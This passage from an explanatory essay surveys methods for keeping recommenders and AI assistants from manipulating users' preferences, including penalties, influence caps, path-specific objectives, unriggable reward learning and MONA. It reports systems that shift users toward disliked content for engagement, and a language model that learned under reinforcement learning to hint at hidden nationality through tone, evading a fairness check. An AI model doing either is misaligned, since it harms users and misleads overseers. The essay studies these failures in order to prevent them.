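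The protection depends on the weights. If each safe version has a weight of only 0.4, the conspiracy theory scores $100 - 40 - 40 = 20$ per step, and leaving the old Bob alone scores 18. Changing him then scores higher again in the long run, although it takes about 100 steps to make up for the first push.

### What the penalty changed

Carroll and colleagues first trained and scored the recommenders with full access to the simulated users' true preferences. The figures are average totals per user:

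| Items judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by showing items that users would have disliked on balance if no recommender had steered their preferences. The penalty raised its combined score from 6.33 to 16.05 but cut its engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers describe this loss as slight, but few companies would agree. The penalized recommender got only about 8% less engagement than the ordinary myopic one, so the loss looks much smaller to a company that has not yet moved to long-horizon training.

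The penalized recommenders were trained to maximize the combined score, so its rise shows only that the training worked. Whether users were better off depends on whether the three versions of the person were the right judges. Plots of where users ended up provide more independent support, because users ended up closer to both safe shifts with the penalty.

In practice, engineers would have to rely on the learned model of users, both to train the recommender and to score it. The next comparison covers only long-horizon recommenders and gives their combined scores:

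| Recommender | True score | Score estimated by the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized, trained on true users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Unpenalized, trained on simulated users | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalized, trained on true users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Penalized, trained on simulated users | 15.52 | 15.15 |

(Here "true users" are those of the test world, and "simulated users" are the learned model's imitation of them.)

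The estimates correctly put both penalized recommenders well ahead of both unpenalized ones, but they were far too favorable to the unpenalized ones. They more than doubled the score of the recommender trained on simulated users. The estimate of its engagement was close, at 6.49 instead of 6.40. The largest error was in how people would have judged the items after a random feed. The model predicted that they would like the items on balance, with a score of 1.48, when they would actually have disliked them, with a score of −1.83.

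So the model underestimated harm where harm was greatest, probably because an unpenalized recommender keeps pushing people in one direction, which rarely happened in the training histories. The estimates also ranked the two penalized recommenders in the wrong order. Such estimates may be good enough to detect a policy that changes people drastically, but not to choose between two similar policies.

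### A cap instead of a penalty

With a penalty, a large enough gain in engagement can still outweigh the cost of changing someone. Kanwal and Tran propose a firm limit, which they call bounded influence. They compare a person's preferences $\theta_t$ under the policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t$$

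Here $d$ is some measure of distance, $B$ limits total influence and $\delta_{\max}$ limits influence at each step. The system must stay within both limits, however much engagement it could gain by exceeding them.

The total adds up the gap at every step, so it depends on how long a shift lasts. A half-point gap that lasts 20 steps uses as much of $B$ as a five-point gap that lasts two.

Kanwal and Tran's other limit restricts how far the person is from the baseline at any moment, although they intend it to control the speed of change. If $\delta_{\max}$ is 2, a system may move someone 2 points from the baseline in a single step but may not let them drift 3 points over 30 steps. Limiting speed would require comparing each step with the one before.

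The formula also compares averages, so a policy with an even chance of moving someone five points to the left or five to the right would pass, because the average would not change. Applied to a whole audience, the formula could also miss a recommender that polarized users symmetrically, as the one in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation did with left-wing and right-wing users. Comparing the full distribution of outcomes would fix this.

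Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a sketch, with no experiment. They do not specify the distance, either limit or the baseline, which in education might be a human tutor rather than no intervention. A cap would depend on the same kind of estimates as the penalty. If a learned model underestimates how far a policy moves people, the policy can exceed the cap without anyone noticing.

### The missing trial on real users

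No published trial appears to have tested either a penalty or a cap of this kind on real users, though parts of the approach have been closer to practice for years. Google's ad experiments measured how earlier exposure had changed people's behavior, and the researchers used the results to predict long-term effects from short-term data. Because they measured clicks, they didn't need a choice model, but they also learned nothing direct about preferences.

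The sleep-reminder campaign seems to have backfired because the recommender learned from people's reactions. A penalty could backfire in a similar way, which is a reason not to trust simulations alone. If the penalty led a recommender to show people more varied items, their responses would become new training data and might reveal ways to engage them that the simulation did not include.

In a fairly modest first trial, a company could randomly assign new users to a penalized recommender, an ordinary one, or a simple feed that serves as the baseline, and later ask all of them to judge the same items. It would learn whether the penalty kept people's judgments closer to those of the baseline group and whether the learned model had predicted the differences. The second result might be more valuable, since every version of the approach depends on the model predicting these differences accurately.

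### Frozen tastes and lost lessons

Carroll and colleagues concede that a system which simply minimized the distance from initial preferences would try to keep people as they are. Their second safe shift reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Under the penalized long-horizon recommender, the items people picked scored 6.21 by their initial preferences but only 5.28 by their current ones. Serving people's earlier preferences better than their current ones would be an odd way to respect someone who joined a service at 13 and is now 25.

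A penalty can also block changes that most people would welcome. The example of Diana, the tired woman who would come to want her AI trainer's nudges, uses the same numbers as Bob's, so the equal weights that protect him from conspiracy theories also stop the trainer from ever nudging her. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a change is good, so designers would have to add good changes to the list of safe shifts one by one. The researchers accept that any such list will be incomplete and that the method will penalize some harmless policies.

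Preference discovery makes this worse. If a listener wrongly believes that she dislikes jazz, the method will probably infer an initial dislike from her picks and count her discovery that she likes it as a shift, so the penalty would discourage the recommender from correcting her mistake. The random recommender helps in principle, since in the model of Della Lena and colleagues people learn fastest when they sample every good alone and equally often. But the total error in that case is $\sigma^2 n^2 / t$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $n$ the number of goods and $t$ the number of experiences. With ten times as many goods, people need a hundred times as many experiences to reach the same total error. With millions of videos, someone might learn very little about what she likes from a year of random viewing.

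These objections apply more strongly to training on the penalty than to computing it. If a company only uses the distance to flag policies for review, a false alarm about a harmless shift wastes some staff time. If it trains on the distance, the same false alarm changes what the system shows people, and nobody reviews it.

### Compared with what?

Both proposals measure influence from a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. Even a random feed influences users. In the test world, it moved most users from around 130° toward 80°, a shift the researchers called natural. If real tastes follow the mere-exposure rule, a random feed would pull them toward the average of whatever is in the catalog. On a platform full of celebrity clips, a growing taste for them would then count as natural, and the owner could change the baseline by changing what the platform hosts.

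Other baselines also have problems. A chronological feed depends on whom people follow, which earlier recommendations may have influenced. Doing nothing is a poor baseline when existing preferences are harmful, as Kanwal and Tran admit for cases such as addiction and discrimination. If a system helped someone stop gambling when their gambling would otherwise have grown worse, comparing the outcome with doing nothing could make that help look like undue influence.

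Carroll and colleagues reply, fairly, that engagement training already assigns induced shifts a value of zero, which is no less arbitrary than a penalty. They also use two safe shifts as baselines, in case either is wrong. This helps only if the two are wrong in different ways, and both leave out what people learn from friends, teachers and their own searching.

Researchers can report the estimated shift against several baselines instead of trying to find the right one. The unpenalized long-horizon recommender did badly by both safe shifts, which is a much better reason to investigate it than a poor result against a random feed alone. If a policy looks harmful by one baseline and harmless by another, its designers can see which assumption about the person's alternatives they have to defend.

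## Removing the incentive to change the person

Designers can also train the system so that changing the person doesn't increase its reward. They then don't have to decide which tastes are good, whereas a penalty requires them to list acceptable shifts and a cap requires them to set a limit on how far people may move. The system may still change people, but only as a side effect.

### Tracing the path to the reward

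A causal influence diagram shows where an incentive could come from. It has one kind of node for the system's decisions, another for its rewards and a third for everything else, such as a user's opinions. Arrows show what can affect what. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) say that a system has a control incentive on something if influencing it is a way to get more reward. They prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on a user's opinions only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the opinions, to the reward.

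A recommender that gets a point per click can gain points by changing people's opinions, because posts can change opinions and opinions affect clicks. Posts also affect clicks directly, and designers want to keep this direct path because it rewards the system for showing people what they already like.

This notion is narrower than Carroll and colleagues' influence incentive, which also counts side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) relates the narrower notion to intention. In its example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys a neighbor's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car. One could likewise ask whether a recommender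 would still play a jazz track if the listener were going to love jazz regardless.

The path test can rule out an incentive but can't show that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) adds that the absence of an incentive to change one variable is little assurance if another variable is a proxy for it. Suppose designers remove the path through people's opinions but leave one through their mood. If the posts that make people angry also harden their opinions, the system may behave much as before.

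Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model of the user's original opinions predicts the clicks, so changing those opinions no longer affects the reward. If engineers train this model on people whose opinions earlier posts have already changed, its predictions will include the influence of those posts, which they were meant to exclude.

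### Scoring an action as if the person had not changed

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalize this idea. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to specify a reward for. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few people would trust a company to write down which beliefs its users should have.

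Ordinary training scores an action $a$ by the total reward $U$ that follows, including any reward that comes from changing the delicate state $Z$. A path-specific objective replaces the real course of the delicate state with the one it would have taken under a default action $\bar a$:

$$\text{ordinary: } E[U(a, Z_a)] \qquad\qquad \text{path-specific: } E[U(a, Z_{\bar a})]$$

Everything else still responds to the real action. Designers can estimate $Z_{\bar a}$ by simulating a policy they trust, applying a rule for how preferences usually develop, or holding preferences at a recorded state. The estimate must not depend on the action they are scoring, or the system will again have an incentive to change the person.

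In the paper's two-step example, a robot tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 point for taking the long way around and 10 for taking the short path, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. The robot can push the person into the river, which earns no points by itself but clears the path. The person's position is the delicate state, and by default they stay where they are.

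| Plan | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Push the person, then take the short path | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The second plan scores 0 under the path-specific objective because the score is calculated as if the person were still blocking the path. The robot therefore takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot treats the short path as clear when it next decides, and takes it.

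The same calculation removes the incentive to show Bob conspiracy theories. When his preferences are held at their original state, showing him one at each of three steps scores −300 instead of 100, while leaving him alone still scores 30.

But suppose Bob has already become a conspiracy theorist. If the default starts from his preferences at the time of each decision, another conspiracy theory scores 100 again. That seems reasonable if a friend persuaded him. But if a stray recommendation did, the system is treating a change it caused by accident as Bob's own taste, and many small changes like this could add up. Always starting from the preferences he had when he joined would prevent this, but the system would then ignore any later change in his tastes.

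### The simulated news site again

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the news site Krueger and colleagues had built, where users come to like whatever they see and training regularly copies the best learners. They treated users' preferences as delicate but let the system build loyalty, because they considered it fair to win people over with good service. They changed only the scores that decide which learners to copy.

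They tried three defaults: preferences stayed as they were at the start, followed a simple rule, or developed under random recommendations. Across 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training. Prediction accuracy and the change in loyalty were about the same as with ordinary training, and training took less than 15% longer. The random-recommendation default did slightly better than the other two.

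The remedy Krueger and colleagues had tried, moving learning algorithms between copies of the site, slowed the drift at first but led to more drift in the end. Swapping them made the predictions more accurate, and an accurate recommender shows people more of the same topic.

Users' preferences drifted even when the recommender chose at random. The path-specific objective removed only the extra drift caused by copying learners whose users had become easier to predict.

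### Harm without an incentive

Removing the incentive to change people keeps them safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to harm them. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed the right way in the right spots but stays shut however much someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions.

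The shift in opinions on X is a reason to doubt that removing the incentive is enough, since the simplest explanation for the shift doesn't involve an incentive. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which the content that best fits someone's current views also radicalizes them. A system that ignores its effect on those views would still show them that content. Researchers can prove that people are unstable by finding one policy that harms them despite having no incentive to change them, but they can't prove that people are stable because they can't test every such policy.

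### An effect no experiment can isolate

Suppose a music service needs to calculate the path-specific score for playing jazz tonight. If it looks only one step ahead, it can measure the score with an experiment. Over several steps, it needs to know how a listener would respond if tonight's jazz had affected her listening history, the playlists built on it and everything else except her taste. No randomized trial includes such a listener, because playing someone jazz affects her taste along with everything else.

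More data would not help, because a theorem that Farquhar and colleagues cite implies that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single step. Programmers can identify them in a simulation because they can set taste and history separately. For real people, engineers would need further assumptions or a model of preferences like the one Carroll and colleagues trained, which was least accurate where the harm was greatest.

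Errors matter less under a path-specific objective than under a penalty, though. If a penalty relies on a model that underestimates a shift, the system can increase its reward by causing the shift. With a path-specific objective, a wrong estimate of $Z_{\bar a}$ makes recommendations worse, but changing the person still doesn't increase the reward as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the system's actions. That condition is hard to meet when engineers keep retraining the product on its own users' records.

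### Asking a parent

Similar problems arise when a system learns what people want while it is already acting on them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a child who can't decide between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as a goal. Achieving that goal earns 10 points if it is banking and 1 point if it is medicine.

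| What the parents would say | What the choice of parent changes | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, but the child doesn't know what | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Banker or doctor, each with an independent 50% chance | The answer, whenever the parents disagree, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor, and the child knows it | The career | Riggable |

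Learning is unriggable if the goal the system learns, averaged over everything that might happen, is the same whatever policy $\pi$ it follows. This means the sum $\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, e(h)$ must not depend on $\pi$, where $h$ is a possible history and $e(h)$ is the average reward function the system would learn from it. Uninfluenceable learning meets the stricter condition that facts about the world determine the goal and the system's actions can only reveal those facts.

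A chess example shows why the weaker condition isn't enough. A coin toss decides which color a program plays, and the program is rewarded if that color wins. Before the toss, the program may reverse the goal so that it is rewarded for losing. Either way, each color has a 50% chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the learning is unriggable. The program will still reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

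Riggable learning can even lead the child to make a choice that is worse whether banking or medicine is the right goal. If asking the mother loses a point, the child in the last row still asks her, since 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. In another test, both parents would have said "doctor". The learner avoided asking either of them, remained half committed to each career and went for the money.

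A recommender that learns what a listener wants from the ratings she gives after a year of its playlists can also rig what it learns, by choosing playlists that lead her toward whichever tastes are easiest to satisfy.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate a remedy with the example of a goal written in an envelope. If a system is told to pursue whatever goal someone *will* write, it can forge the note and choose its own goal. If it must instead pursue the goal that person *would have* written had nobody switched the system on, it gains nothing by forging the note.

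The drawback is that designers have to specify in advance whose answers count and under what conditions, because a learning process that people can modify while the system runs is almost certainly riggable. They even have to define "asking" and "parent" precisely. Treating Alice's first request for healthy food as final would have kept her assistant from talking her out of her worries. But if her doctor later recommended a different diet, the assistant could not take this into account unless its designers had provided for it.

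### Why fixes for reward tampering may not protect users

Many of these ideas come from research on reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the program or feedback that scores it. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of the fixes for reward tampering don't carry over to tampering with users. A recommender's reward function is usually a fixed rule, such as one point per click, and the user isn't part of it. Her tastes determine what happens after each recommendation, so a system that changes them is tampering with its environment rather than the scoring rule.

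*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) spells out the assumptions behind two ways to remove the incentive to change the person. In one, the system infers the intended reward function from what people tell it. In the other, it uses the reward function people would have chosen if the system had followed a safe policy. Both assume that the thing they protect gives no information about what will happen next in the world. A user's tastes violate this assumption because they determine her clicks, and a recommender that couldn't learn from clicks would be useless.

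Kasirzadeh and Evans think one fix, having the system plan as if its current reward function will not change, might carry over to recommenders. There it amounts to the predicted-clicks design. They object that nobody knows how to build a detailed enough model of a user's tastes or how to let that model change naturally. Someone who became interested in politics on her own would still see little political content, because the model would be out of date.

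The formal part of this argument doesn't apply to path-specific objectives, because they keep the arrow from tastes to clicks and remove the arrows through which the system's actions affect tastes. The practical part still applies, because the predicted-clicks design is itself a path-specific objective with preferences held fixed, and any better default needs the missing account of how tastes change naturally.

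### Uses in language models

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane and Ward, 2023) tested two ways to prevent deception in two simple games. One was path-specific objectives, and the other was shielding, which detects an unsafe policy and replaces it with a safe one. Both worked, but shielding tended to earn more reward. Path-specific objectives therefore seem most useful where designers can't recognize the harm well enough to block it, as is often true of changes in taste.

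Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) introduce a related method for language models called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. The system can still learn long plans that make sense to the overseer, but no step gets credit for rewards that actually arrive later. The researchers prove that this removes the control incentive on all later states and rewards.

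One test of MONA used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, which had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text. In the data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it did not learn to do this, and it scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality. The hints returned when approval depended on the actual decisions of a frozen copy of the model.

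MONA would remove a chatbot's reward for influencing users today so that they give better ratings next week, but not its reward for flattering them now. The researchers say that MONA can't fix sycophancy within a single reply and leaves an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. They also advised against using it on the systems of the time, because it may reduce performance and those systems could do only limited harm.

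*Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) uses a counterfactual to protect a chatbot's answers from sycophancy. The method uses as its reference what the model would report if the context contained no pressure to agree, while still letting real evidence change the answer. It does not address the chatbot's influence on the user.

No one appears to have published work on training a chatbot with its users' beliefs as the delicate state. This would be harder than with a recommender, because people often use chatbots to change what they themselves believe. A tutor scored as if the student's knowledge had developed without the lesson would get no credit for teaching. Designers would have to separate the beliefs a chatbot may try to change from those it should leave alone, and a single conversation about diet or money can involve both.

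## Choosing which version of the person does the judging

Designers need someone to judge which changes a chatbot may make to a person and which it should avoid. The obvious judge is that person, but the change can alter their verdict. For example, Alice asked for help eating well, but her assistant changed her into someone who was content with fast food.

Carroll and colleagues define the problem exactly in their 2024 paper. Each condition $\theta$ that some policy could bring about counts as a possible self, with its own reward function $R_\theta$. A policy $\pi$ is best by that self's lights if it maximizes:

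$$EU_\theta(\pi) = E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

Here, one self judges all $H$ steps, including those at which the person is a different self. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every self the person could become. Bob's situation is ambiguous in this sense. Over ten steps, the Bob who dislikes conspiracy theories gives 100 points to a recommender that leaves him alone and −1,000 to one that keeps showing him conspiracy theories. Bob the conspiracy theorist gives −1,000 to the first and 1,000 to the second.

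Differences between versions of a person create no ambiguity about which policy to choose as long as one policy is best for all of them. When no single policy is, choosing any training objective means favoring some versions over others, whether or not the engineers have thought about it.

### Eight possible rules

The paper compares eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose reward function scores each step:

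| Objective | Rule | Motivation | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step judges that step | They are the one living through it | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end judges every step | People often judge better in hindsight | Rewards producing a self that approves |
| Initial | The person at the start judges every step | Later changes of mind can't raise the score | Locks in the starting preferences, yet can still push people away from them |
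| Natural-shift | The person as they would have become without the system judges | Leaves room for ordinary growth | Can't aim for anything better than that growth, and can still push people off course |
| Constrained real-time | Real-time, but only among policies that leave the course of the person's preferences unchanged | Excludes influence by definition | Often allows little except inaction |
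| Myopic | The present person judges the next step only | The system can't plan to profit from a change | Still favors clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One chosen self judges every step | Some selves are better judges than others | Someone has to choose the self, and the system can still push the person away from it |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | Every self must rate the policy at least as high as inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one self and worse for none | No self loses by its own lights | Often allows only inaction |

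Some of these objectives are already in use. The penalty based on a random feed and the path-specific scores with a natural default both resemble the natural-shift objective. Training a chatbot on ratings resembles the final objective if each word counts as a step, because raters judge an answer after reading it. If each reply counts as a step, the training resembles the myopic objective.

The final objective leaves a system most free to change the person. Under the real-time objective, changing Bob scores higher than leaving him alone only when there are at least three steps. Under the final objective, one step is enough, because the new Bob rates the push that changed him at 100, while the old Bob would have rated being left alone at only 10.

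### The poet who hates poetry

Serving the preferences a person starts with can also go wrong, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he never starts, but his AI assistant could motivate him, and once he lives as a poet he comes to hate it. Before he starts, Derek rates every step of that life highly. An assistant that serves those initial preferences therefore pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he rates every step −10 once he is living it. Changing his preferences does nothing for the assistant's objective and is only a side effect of giving him the life he originally wanted.

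In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, so he rates his situation at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An assistant can get him to two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. By his original standard, the result is perfect and scores 0, but the anxious Charlie rates it −5 because he worries more and still misses his target.

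The final objective, which relies on Derek's judgment at the end, doesn't help him either. Its best policy keeps him working on his poetry until the last step and then lets him stop. His ambition apparently returns once he stops, so he looks back with approval on a life he hated while living it.

Optimizing for the initial objective can also keep people's preferences where they began, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when engineers learn his preferences, the best policy under that objective is to show him conspiracy theories at every step. If he loses interest by chance, the system tries to revive it, regardless of what he then says he wants. Collecting new ratings periodically may not help, because if Bob is still a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

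A thought experiment in the paper shows how lock-in could look to an observer. A player and a robot make soup in a cooking game, where each soup takes three onions and one plate. The player comes to like adding onions or delivering plates more by doing it. At first, she cares only about the score and delivering plates. A robot serving those initial preferences would stop her from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when doing so would help the score, because a single onion would halve her liking for delivering plates. A robot with the real-time objective might instead keep her from the plates until she learned to like adding onions, since each soup gives her three onions to add and only one plate to deliver.

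The forum paper *static vs dynamic alignment* argues that an AI should follow what someone currently wants, not what they wanted when it was trained, though it says training is more likely to produce an AI that does the latter. An AI that followed present wants would let Bob stop if he lost interest. But it would treat Derek oddly, pushing him toward poetry while he longed for it, letting him stop once he hated it, and pushing him again if the longing came back.

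### Giving every self a veto

The last row of the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it satisfies this condition for every reachable $\theta$, where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Each self compares only its own two totals, so nobody has to decide whether ten points mean the same thing to two different selves.

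The test does sometimes allow a change. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI can encourage either career or do nothing. In the paper's example, all three possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst. Suppose they give these points:

| Policy | Stuck Taylor | Taylor the cook | Taylor the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourage cooking | 5 | 10 | 2 |
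| Encourage teaching | 5 | 2 | 10 |

The situation is normatively ambiguous because the cook and the teacher have different favorites. But every version of Taylor prefers either kind of encouragement to doing nothing, so both policies pass the rule and inaction fails. The rule doesn't settle which career to encourage. It is also fragile, because if the teacher rated life as a cook −1 instead of 2, encouraging cooking would fail, even though a Taylor who became a cook would never be the teacher who objects.

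Diana, whose AI trainer could nudge her to exercise, gets no help at all:

| Policy, per step | Tired Diana | Energized Diana |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Nudge her | −100 | 100 |

Each nudge lowers the tired Diana's total by 110 points, so any policy that includes a nudge fails the test. The energized Diana gives inaction −100 per step, but inaction can't fail, because the test compares every policy with inaction, which always ties with itself.

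A more powerful system also faces more vetoes, because the selves that count include any it could bring about, even by deceit. If it can change people in more ways, there are more possible selves, and each helpful action has to satisfy all of them.

In Charlie's case the test errs in the other direction. By the paper's own results, frightening him into aiming for three units of water passes the test. This is probably because each self compares the outcomes with its own level of worry held fixed. The calm Charlie doesn't count anxiety he doesn't feel, and the anxious Charlie would be anxious either way, so neither counts the harm of becoming anxious. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess and acknowledge that selves in their model can't directly rate a change from one self to another. Still, the result undercuts their claim that the test guarantees no harm to any self.

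### Is there a satisfactory objective?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are impractically cautious, and that there may be no definitive notion of the best policy for people who change. The examples support the first claim well, since one clear failure is enough to make an objective unsafe to use as a general rule. They support the second less well, because testing eight objectives on five toy examples can't rule out another objective that avoids both problems.

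Whether an objective is too cautious also depends on how the system is used. The researchers rated how acceptably each objective behaves in the five examples, and invited readers to disagree. By their ratings, the constrained real-time objective never behaves badly, because it chooses inaction every time. Inaction has little downside in examples built to show the dangers of influence, but it would make a tutor or a therapy chatbot pointless.

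A better argument for the conclusion is that Bob and Diana have identical numbers, so no objective that uses only those numbers, including any not yet proposed, can treat them differently. A critic could answer that the model lacks information, such as whether the person asked for help or whether the system lied. The paper proves that engineers could write any rule for scoring whole histories as an ordinary reward function, provided the state includes everything that has happened so far. A better rule is therefore mathematically possible, though Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could record and elicit everything relevant, which is a serious practical difficulty.

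They remain cautiously optimistic because people generally help one another acceptably without an agreed theory of how to help someone whose preferences will change. Similarly, societies hold elections even though no voting method meets every reasonable requirement.

This is a good reason to aim for acceptable help instead of the best possible help, but it is less reassuring about systems trained on a score. A friend who talks someone into taking up running will hear about it if it goes badly, and she doesn't choose her words by what has raised ratings among millions of strangers. She can also use good judgment without stating a rule, whereas an optimizer needs a signal, and somebody has to decide whose approval it records.

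### Weights, causes and roles

Governments face the same question when they nudge people, for example by listing healthy food first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudging, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would judge themselves better off afterward, given clear thinking and all the evidence. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes someone who prefers to stay childless until a government nudge leads them to adopt. The new parent loves the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test, although it served an aim the person didn't have. Better evidence and clearer thinking wouldn't change the parent's judgment, because it reflects new values and not a mistake. Applying the test to the person's earlier values as well would block this nudge. Carroll and colleagues describe their own test as a generalization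 of that idea.

Pettigrew's broader approach to such choices is to give each self a weight and average their ratings. If the energized Diana has weight $w$ and the tired Diana $1-w$, a nudge beats inaction when:

$$100w - 100(1-w) > -100w + 10(1-w)$$

This holds when $w$ is above about 35%. Bob's numbers are the same, so his threshold is too. Anyone who wants to nudge Diana and protect Bob must give the energized Diana a weight above that threshold and the conspiracy-theorist Bob a weight below it, so they have to make the moral judgment when they choose the weights, before any averaging. The method also needs both selves to use the same scale. Carroll and colleagues add that someone who reconsiders the weights at every decision could end up with inconsistent plans. *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI* applies the averaging to an AI whose own goals can change, and finds that without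 an added penalty the AI would have a reason to manipulate people into changing those goals.

Much recent work instead tries to keep systems up to date with people. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), the common idea is to respond to gradual changes in norms and expectations rather than rely on a snapshot. But a system that follows every gradual change will also follow the ones it caused. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that the right response to a shift in someone's moral preferences depends on the reason for it. A system should follow later answers that come from fuller deliberation, but it might ignore a change with a less legitimate cause.

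A rule of this kind needs a record of how the person's preferences changed. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) describes the reward machine, which keeps track of earlier events. In its example, dessert earns a reward only if it comes after the main course. A similar rule could count a new preference only if the person had first asked for help in changing. Engineers would still need to know which requests the system had prompted.

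Kanwal and Tran expect that the every-self test would often recommend inaction in real settings. They would have a system maximize its estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints. The system must stay within their cap on influence and must not leave the final self looking back with too much dissatisfaction. It must also limit conflict between the person's momentary wants and deeper values, avoid making the beliefs behind the person's preferences less accurate, and keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

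The constraint on beliefs distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories would give him false beliefs and exercise would not do that to her. Alice's case is harder to judge because soothing her worries about health reduced the conflict between what she craved and what she valued, and the final Alice approves. Two of the five constraints therefore count in favor of what her assistant did, and it would violate the one on beliefs only if the soothing made her beliefs less accurate. Kanwal and Tran accept that their constraints are not uniquely correct.

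*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) gives more importance to whether people can still reconsider. Its standard is whether they have meaningful options, understand the consequences, and can refuse, leave or revise their aims. An assistant could fulfill every request Alice makes and still fail this standard if she gradually lost the ability to want anything else. The standard is easier to meet than a universal veto because it doesn't require a person's earlier and later selves to agree. However, a system could still persuade people a great deal without closing off any of their options.

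*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Carroll co-wrote, proposes that an AI should meet the norms of its role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, rather than match anyone's preferences. This avoids having to choose which version of a person should judge. It also means that Bob's and Diana's cases can be judged differently even though their numbers are identical. People who sign up with a trainer have asked for some pushing, and a good trainer knows when to stop, but people don't open a news app to become conspiracy theorists. The norms are much less settled for a general chatbot, which the same person may use as both a tutor and a confidant.

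## When an induced enjoyment or judgment still counts toward well-being

A good tutor or trainer may lead people to enjoy things they used to dislike. Whether this improves their well-being, in the philosophical sense of what is ultimately good for them, may depend on what they enjoy, how they came to enjoy it, or both. Three invented cases help separate these two factors.

Tara finds Bartók's string quartets harsh until a tutor teaches her to follow the themes as they pass between the instruments. Colin finds them just as harsh. Without his knowledge, an app on his phone plays a few seconds of the quartets before each piece of good news it delivers, and after some months he enjoys them. The app uses the same method to make Wes enjoy clips of progress bars filling up, which are worthless if anything is. All three now spend an hour each evening on what they have come to enjoy and rate it 8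 out of 10.

| Theory or condition | What makes the enjoyment count | Tara | Colin | Wes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | It is pleasant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Desire satisfaction | The person gets what they want | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enjoying the good | It is pleasure in something good | Yes | Only if what is good in the music causes it | Little or not at all |
| Authentic happiness | The person is satisfied, informed and autonomous | Yes | Not as things stand | Not as things stand |
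| Endorsement | The person wants to have this taste | Yes | If he is glad of it | If he is glad of it |
| Historical autonomy | The person would not have resisted how the taste arose | Yes | If he would have accepted the conditioning | If he would have accepted the conditioning |

Colin and Wes acquired their tastes in the same way, so a condition on origins alone can't explain why Wes's evenings seem emptier.

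### Pleasure and satisfied desires

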